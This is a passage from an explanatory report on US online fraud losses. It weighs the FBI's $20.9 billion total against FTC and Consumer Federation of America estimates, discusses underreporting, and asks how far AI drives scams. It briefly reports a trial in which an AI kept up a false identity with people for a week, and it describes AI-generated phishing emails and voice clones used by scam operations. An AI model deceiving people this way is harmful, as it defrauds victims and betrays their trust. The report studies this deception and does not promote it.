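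Installing a free app is also much easier than sending someone your savings, and the researchers say their 46% figure should not be read as a prediction of financial loss. The trial does show that an AI from early 2025 could keep up a false identity for a week with people who had no reason to suspect it. This makes it more plausible that some victims in the FBI's data talked to an AI without knowing it.

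### Cloned voices

The newest voice study compares AI clones with the natural variation in people's speech. In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) played pairs of recordings to 1,290 listeners and asked whether the same person was speaking. Listeners said "same" 69% of the time when both were real recordings of one person from different occasions, 59% when one was an AI clone of that person, and 26% when the recordings were of two different people with similar backgrounds.

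The clones fooled listeners in most cases, and listeners accepted them at a rate about three-quarters of the way from the rate for a stranger's voice to the rate for the real one. Although 41% of people rejected a clone, 31% also rejected the real voice, so the 41% rate doesn't show that the clones were poor fakes.

In an earlier study, *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025), listeners matched a clone to the real speaker more often, about 80% of the time. That study's recordings of each person came from a single project, while Tang and Groh used different interviews and podcasts, which probably made matching harder for their listeners.

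Barrington and colleagues also told a separate group of 300 people that some voices were artificial and asked which ones. These listeners recognized clones as AI 61% of the time and real voices as real 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, listeners tended to label clones as human, even though the clones were made from little data and at low cost. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training did not help people tell the difference, although their brains responded differently afterward.

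The listeners in these studies mostly heard strangers, or public figures they didn't recognize, and none of them had just answered a call from a crying grandchild. People know their relatives' voices much better, which should make a clone easier to catch, but a bad line and panic would make it harder, and it's not clear which matters more. The scam already worked without cloning, so even a perfect clone would add only the victims who would otherwise have noticed the wrong voice.

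### What people inside scam operations describe

To find out whether criminals use AI in practice, Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in Southeast Asian scam operations, including 115 low-level workers, most of them survivors of trafficking. The researchers added detailed questions about AI in late 2024, and all 34 people they interviewed after that reported using ChatGPT in their daily work.

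Scam workers mainly used AI to translate messages, improve their tone and draft replies from the chat so far. Many operations also used face-swapping software in short video calls so that a worker could pass as the person in the profile photos. A minority of interviewees described attempts at automation, such as having one worker use AI to run several chats at once, but none described an AI that ran a whole scam.

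The interviewees knew which tools they had used, so this evidence does not depend on victims noticing AI or on software that tries to detect AI-written text. But the researchers found them through charities, survivor networks and personal contacts, not by random selection, and for safety reasons they made no recordings. A result of 34 out of 34 suggests that AI was common in these operations, not that every scam group uses it. The researchers work at universities and had European Union funding for AI safety, so they have less to gain from an alarming result than a company that sells fraud protection, though alarming results do attract attention.

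Reuters journalists who worked with Heiding and Lermen also documented that criminals had abducted people and forced them to use language models in scam factories. According to Heiding and Lermen, OpenAI has reported disrupting more than 40 malicious networks that used its models. An AI company can see activity on its own service that victims can't, but it can't see what criminals do with a competitor's model or one they run themselves. It also has an interest in showing that it catches misuse. The number of networks doesn't show how much money they took or how much of it they got because of AI.

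The interviews support the FBI's belief that many victims of investment scams don't realize AI was involved. If the compounds behind these scams routinely use ChatGPT, AI played some part in far more than 7% of investment losses, the share reported in complaints that mention AI. That part may often have been small, for example where ChatGPT replaced an older translation program.

### Why more clicks don't translate into a dollar figure

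A scam's total losses depend on how many people the criminals reach, how many respond, how many of those pay, and how much each one pays. The experiments measure something close to how many respond. Applying their results to the FBI's total would require assuming that the other three factors stay the same, or guessing how they change.

Heiding and colleagues estimated that AI could make phishing up to 50 times as profitable. They found no credible figure for how often a click leads to money, so they borrowed rates from online marketing, where 0.6% to 7.9% of clicks lead to a sale, depending on the industry. They also assumed each successful attack brings in $136.

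At the paper's middle rate of 2.35%, an AI email would bring in an average of about $1.72 and a generic one about $0.37, based on calculations from the paper's figures. The AI email earns almost five times as much because it gets almost five times as many clicks. But earnings are 13 times higher at the highest marketing rate than at the lowest, so the unknown step affects earnings more than the measured one, clicking. At the lowest rate, a scammer who could earn an average US wage elsewhere would be worse off using AI to phish.

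The researchers also left out the time needed to turn a click into money. This may matter little for a stolen card number, but turning a click into money is most of the work in an investment scam. The average investment fraud complaint to the FBI in 2025 also involved $118,500, far more than $136.

Even when a victim believes a scam, a bank may block the payment. An 85-year-old retired physician who clicked in Heiding and Lermen's test told them he had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank declined the transaction. A more convincing email would not have changed the bank's decision. Criminals can avoid some bank checks by asking for cryptocurrency, but they could do that without AI.

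Labor costs are another reason for caution. Many scam groups force trafficked people to do the work, so a chatbot could save them less than it would if they hired skilled writers at normal wages. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that forced labor was cheaper than paying AI companies for automated chats, and that cost was the main barrier to replacing workers. Their accounts go up to 2025, and prices may have changed since.

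How the compounds divide work also limits what AI can add. In one operation in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% contacted targets and built trust, the tasks most suited to AI. They then handed victims over to senior staff, who persuaded them to invest. Insiders said this stage was too important to leave to a machine. If AI doubled the number of trusting victims, the operation would also need enough experienced staff to persuade them to invest.

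The trial compared an AI with a newly trained person working alone, so its result of 46% against 18% is a poor guide to how much more a real group could steal. Many scam workers already have scripts, supervisors and ChatGPT, so full automation could add much less. It could even reduce the amount stolen if the AI made mistakes that a practiced worker would avoid.

### Cheaper scams and more targets

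Even so, AI could increase losses without outperforming a skilled scammer, as long as it is good enough and cheap. In the test by Czybik and colleagues, the human expert got 24 clicks from 100 emails after almost 12 hours of work. The AI had less than half the expert's click rate, but it got 330 clicks from 3,310 emails at about three cents each. Writing that many by hand would have taken the expert about 390 hours.

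Scam workers drop people who reply slowly, ask too many questions or have little money, because long conversations take time. If AI cut that time to almost nothing, a group could keep talking to all of them. AI translation also lets groups target people in more countries. The people Gressel and colleagues interviewed used AI to write to targets in Arabic, Cantonese, Spanish, Portuguese, French and Italian.

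Cheap forced labor may not hold back automation for long. Gressel and colleagues expect groups to automate more as AI gets cheaper and police raid more compounds, since software is easier to move than hundreds of captive workers. They call full automation inevitable. This forecast rests partly on the assumption that criminals will copy legitimate companies, but the incentives they describe are real.

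If conversations with victims become cheaper, scammers should defraud more people, including many with less to lose. Investment fraud fits this pattern because complaints rose in 2025 while the average loss fell, though larger scam compounds or more reporting could also explain that. Phishing complaints stayed level, possibly because sending bulk email already cost almost nothing. AI may save scammers the most money in scams that require someone to keep replying to the victim.

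## What the total misses and how other estimates compare

The FBI's $20.9 billion includes only losses reported to IC3. Surveys consistently show that most fraud victims never contact a federal agency, but they don't reliably measure how much money the FBI's total leaves out. Estimates of what fraud costs Americans each year range from about $31 billion to $196 billion, and one 2026 headline gives a figure above $500 billion.

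### Why victims do not report

In a Gallup and Stop Scams Alliance survey about scams in 2025, 79% of victims told at least one organization, but only 13% of the scams reached federal law enforcement or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency. About 55% of victims told a bank or other financial institution and 18% told state or local police, according to Claims Journal's *Americans Are Inundated With Scams. Why Do So Few Victims Report Them?* (2026). The pattern is similar in AP-NORC's *Fifty-eight percent of adults report receiving scam attempts daily*, where 58% of victims had told their bank or card company and 15% had told federal law enforcement.

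Many of the people in the Gallup survey who told nobody had practical reasons: 75% did not think a report would help them get their money back, 64% did not think it would help stop future scams, and 58% did not know where to report. They were mostly right about the money, since IC3's team froze about 3% of reported losses in 2025. Associated Press and Frontline journalists interviewed 58 victims for Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026), and only one had recovered anything, through a settlement with her bank.

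Shame can also keep victims from reporting. One of the 58, a widower named Simon, lost $800,000 to a scammer who posed as a woman he met online. He is too ashamed to tell most of his family. He did try to report the theft to the local police and the FBI, but says the police told him to "kiss that money goodbye". The article attributes most underreporting to embarrassment, but that may be too simple given the reasons in the Gallup survey. Shame is probably strongest in sextortion, where the FBI says shame, fear and confusion often keep victims from asking for help.

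Older people are less likely to report scams, according to *Consumer Protection* (Bagdoyan, 2026), Senate testimony for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Some of their losses come to light only because a relative or caretaker reports them. In 2024, someone other than the victim filed about 16% of the reports that the FTC received directly about victims aged 80 and over. The median loss in those reports was $6,000, compared with $1,650 for the age group as a whole (FTC, 2025).

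### Victims who do not know yet

Some victims don't report because they still believe the scammer. In 2025, agents in Operation Level Up warned 3,780 people about fake cryptocurrency investments, and 78% of them still believed the scammer when they were warned. One woman was about to sell her house to invest $500,000, and another victim was about to cash out $750,000 from a retirement account.

The 78% applies only to people the agents found, often while the scam was still running and the victim could see a growing balance on the screen, so it is not the share of all victims who never find out. Most of the people they found would presumably have learned the truth when they tried to withdraw their money, so being unaware of the scam probably delays more complaints than it prevents. A scam that began in late 2025 may not enter the FBI's figures until 2026 or later. Surveys also miss these people,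 because someone who still trusts the platform will not describe it as a scam.

### Ransomware's missing costs

The FBI recorded 3,611 ransomware complaints in 2025, with losses of $32.3 million, or about $9,000 per complaint. The FBI says this figure is too low. It normally excludes repair costs and lost business, time, wages, files and equipment. A manufacturer that refused to pay a ransom but closed for a week and rebuilt its network could therefore appear in the FBI's table with no loss.

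Some victims also report no loss amount, and others report the attack directly to an FBI field office, so IC3's figures leave it out. The $32.3 million is therefore closer to a partial count of ransom payments than to the cost of ransomware.

The omission affects the ransomware figure more than the headline total. If the true cost of ransomware were 50 times the recorded amount, including it would add about $1.6 billion, or 8%, to the $20.9 billion.

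### Four other estimates

Americans reported losing $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, according to the FTC's *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), the agency's testimony to Congress in March. The Associated Press story in Fortune also gives this FTC total. The FTC has also published low and high estimates of all fraud losses in 2024, including unreported ones. The July update of the Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026) gives a figure of $148.2 billion for 2025. The Fortune headline mentions estimates "upwards of $500 billion annually".

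| Figure | Year | Whose losses and what kind | Method | Assumed reporting rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20.9 billion (FBI) | 2025 | People and organizations, any online crime | Sum of complaints | None |
| $15.9 billion (FTC) | 2025 | Consumers, fraud online or offline | Sum of reports | None |
| $31.3 billion (FTC, low) | 2024 | Same | Reported losses scaled up | 2.0% of losses under $1,000, 6.7% up to $10,000, 100% above |
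| $195.9 billion (FTC, high) | 2024 | Same | Reported losses scaled up | 2.0% of losses under $1,000, 6.7% above |
| $148.2 billion (Consumer Federation of America) | 2025 | Same as the FBI's | FBI total × 7.1 | 14% |
| Over $500 billion (Fortune headline) | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given |

The FBI and FTC totals overlap, so adding them to get $36.8 billion would count some losses twice. IC3 is one of nearly 180 sources that contribute reports to the FTC's database, the Consumer Sentinel Network. The FTC also sends some reports of large losses to IC3 (almost 700 in 2024), and some victims presumably file with both agencies.

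IC3 contributes only part of its data to Sentinel. The FTC's figures for people aged 60 and over give a rough idea of how much. In 2024, this age group's reported losses in Sentinel were about $2.4 billion without the IC3 data and about $3.9 billion with it (calculated from the FTC's percentages). The same age group reported $4.9 billion in losses to IC3 that year, so perhaps a third of that money was in both databases.

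To estimate a range for unreported losses, the FTC relied on a study of nine of its own fraud cases. The researcher compared the companies' customer records with Sentinel reports to see which customers had complained. On average, 2.0% had complained in cases with an average loss under $1,000, and 6.7% in cases with a higher average loss.

The FTC then divided the reported losses by these rates. Losses under $1,000 came to $154 million, which implies a true total of $7.7 billion. Larger losses came to $12.6 billion, which implies about $188 billion. The two implied totals add up to the high estimate of $195.9 billion.

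None of the nine cases had an average loss of $10,000 or more, but losses of that size account for 93% of the money reported to Sentinel. For its low estimate, the FTC assumed that victims had reported all losses of this size. That assumption lowers the estimate for these losses from about $176 billion to $11.8 billion, and the total to $31.3 billion. The two estimates differ only in what they assume about large losses, for which the FTC had no data.

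Neither extreme seems likely. Sentinel can't contain every large loss, since IC3 passes on only some of its complaints. But people who lose a retirement account probably report it more often than customers who lost $2,000 to a company the FTC later sued. The FTC told Congress that losses "could be as high as" $195.9 billion. The Associated Press reported this as an estimate that real losses "were close to $200 billion" and didn't mention the low figure.

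The Consumer Federation of America estimates losses of $148 billion. In a 2017 federal survey of 51,200 adults, 14% of financial fraud victims had reported the crime to the police. The group therefore multiplies all of the FBI's $20.877 billion by about 7.1 (1 divided by 14%).

The survey asked individuals about reporting to the police, not businesses about reporting to IC3, so a victim who calls only the local police counts toward the 14% but not toward the FBI's total. The group also multiplies business losses by 7.1, which turns $3.0 billion of business email compromise losses into $21.6 billion. It describes the $148.2 billion as money lost by Americans, although the FBI's total includes complaints from abroad and the group's own table of US states adds up to $134.0 billion.

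In a press release, the Consumer Federation of America (2026) says that losses rose 25.8% and that AI-enabled fraud "added another $6.3 billion". Its estimate of $148.2 billion is the FBI's total multiplied by a fixed 7.1, so it can only grow at the same rate as that total, and the 25.8% is not new evidence of growth. The $6.3 billion is the $893 million in AI-related complaints multiplied by 7.1, and it is already included in the $148.2 billion. Multiplying also can't correct for victims who filed a complaint without realizing AI was involved.

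The group considers its estimate conservative because some studies have found lower reporting rates. Others have found higher rates. In the March edition, the Consumer Federation of America cites an April 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which 26% of people who had lost money to an online scam or attack contacted law enforcement. At that rate, the 2025 total, including unreported losses, would be about $80 billion.

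The group checked its first estimate, $119 billion for 2024, against a survey by IPX1031, a financial services company. If 30% of adults lost an average of $1,600, the total would be about $128 billion. But in Gallup's survey, only one in ten adults said someone in their household had lost money or given scammers access to an account in 2025, according to ConsumerAffairs' *American consumers are being bombarded with scams*. That would be about 13 million households, and with the same average loss the total would be only about $21 billion. Neither survey-based total is reliable, since a survey can easily miss the few people with enormous losses, and the agreement between $119 billion and $128 billion looks like luck.

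The Fortune headline gives a figure **above $500 billion** without a source or any indication of whether it covers the United States or the world. It may be worldwide, since the article describes the size of the global scam industry just before it turns to American losses.

If losses in the United States alone were $500 billion, victims reported only about 4% of them to IC3. FTC surveys of mass-market fraud found a similar rate, with 4.8% of victims complaining to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. But the median loss in the 2017 survey was $100, and three-quarters of victims lost $250 or less, so that rate is weak evidence of how often people report the six-figure losses that make up much of the FBI's total.

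The government has no estimate of its own that covers all agencies, and in 2025 the GAO recommended that the FBI, the FTC and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau produce one together. According to Bagdoyan, the FBI replied that this would divert resources from law enforcement and that agencies such as the FTC were better placed to lead the work. The agencies also lack a common definition of a scam. When the GAO asked the FBI for its 2023 scam losses, the FBI gave a figure of $10.55 billion, compared with its published total of $12.5 billion for all online crime that year.

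### Scaling up the $20.9 billion

The simplest way to estimate total losses is to divide reported losses by the share that victims report:

| Share of losses reported | Implied total | Unreported losses |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $418 billion | $397 billion |
| 15% | $139 billion | $118 billion |
| 30% | $70 billion | $49 billion |

The first two rates are close to ones that Bagdoyan cites, and 30% is slightly above Pew's figure. But the published rates are shares of victims rather than of money, so using them this way assumes that victims who didn't file lost as much on average as those who did. Among IC3 complaints with a loss, the average was about $65,000 in 2024, while fewer than half of the affected households in Gallup's survey had lost more than $500.

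An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose 900 people lose $500 each and 100 people lose $100,000 each, for a total of $10.45 million. If 5% of the first group and 40% of the second file a complaint, IC3 receives 85 complaints with losses of $4.02 million. The 8.5% of victims who reported account for 38% of the money. Dividing $4.02 million by 8.5% to estimate total losses gives $47 million, about 4.5 times the true total.

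Large losses are probably reported more often than small ones, because the victim has more to recover, a bank or lawyer may suggest filing, and relatives are more likely to find out. In the FTC's nine cases, the reporting rate was more than three times as high where the average loss was above $1,000.

Some large losses probably go unreported, because a bigger loss can bring more shame and a company may keep quiet to protect its reputation. The Consumer Federation of America acknowledges that victims with larger losses may report more often, but says there is no established national estimate of the difference. The table's lower totals seem more plausible than its highest, but without such an estimate, choosing among them is still a guess.

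### Whether people reported more in 2025

A small change in reporting habits could change the FBI's total substantially. If victims reported 14% of their losses in 2024 and 17.5% in 2025, reported losses would rise by 25% even if actual losses stayed the same. N.C. Cooperative Extension's *FBI Marks 25 Years of Cybercrime* (2026) attributes the long-term growth in complaints partly to "a more informed and engaged public", but does not measure this effect.

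The best test would be a survey that asked victims the same questions about both years. None of the surveys cited by the FTC or the Consumer Federation of America does this. The FTC surveyed consumers about mass-market fraud several times, but the latest results it cites are from 2017. More recent surveys asked different people different questions:

| Survey | Victims | Reported to | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
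| Bureau of Justice Statistics, 2017 | Victims of financial fraud | Police | 14% |
| Pew Research Center, April 2025 | Adults who lost money to an online scam or attack | Law enforcement | 26% |
| Global Anti-Scam Alliance, 2025 | Scam victims | Law enforcement | About 10% |
| Gallup, about 2025 | Scam victims | State or local police | 18% |
| AP-NORC, 2026 | Adults who say they have been scammed | State or local authorities | 28% |

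The shares from 2025 and 2026 range from 10% to 28%, so differences in wording and who counts as a victim could easily hide a real trend or create a false one. Even a repeated survey would need to be very large. If one in ten people is affected, a survey of 5,000 adults would find about 500 victims, and a reporting rate of 13% would have a margin of error of about three percentage points, roughly the size of the change that would explain the entire 2025 rise.

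Some indirect evidence suggests that reporting can change quickly. Two economists found that when the FTC made its reporting website easier to use, the number of reports rose substantially, especially among older adults, and fewer people left out their age. IC3's 2025 data look similar, with more complaints from older people and a smaller share without an age.

The disappearance of the British complaints probably explains part of the drop in missing ages. But even if none of those complaints had included an age, the share of other complaints without one would still have fallen from about 28% to 21%. It would be useful to know whether IC3 changed its form between the two years.

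Factors specific to IC3 would not explain everything, however, because the FTC's figures also rose. Fraud reports to the FTC increased from 2.6 million to 3 million, or about 15%, and reported losses grew by about a quarter. These figures are not fully independent of IC3's, and publicity about scams could have raised reporting to both agencies.

Operation Level Up might also have prompted some victims to file, but it can't explain much of the increase. Agents have notified more than 8,000 people since January 2024, fewer than half of them in 2025, so notifications don't seem to have increased that year.

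The growth in large losses is the strongest evidence that the rise in reported losses isn't due only to people becoming more willing to report. Between 2020 and 2024, the number of older adults who told the FTC they had lost more than $100,000 rose by 351%, while reports of losses under $10,000 rose by 39%. If greater willingness to report were the only cause, both should have grown at about the same rate, unless that willingness increased mostly among those with the most to lose.

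The FBI's figures for 2025 show a weaker version of the same pattern. The number of people over 60 who reported losing more than $100,000 rose by about two-thirds, while total complaints from that age group rose 37%. More reporting may well account for part of the 2025 increase, but it does not easily explain why the largest losses grew fastest.
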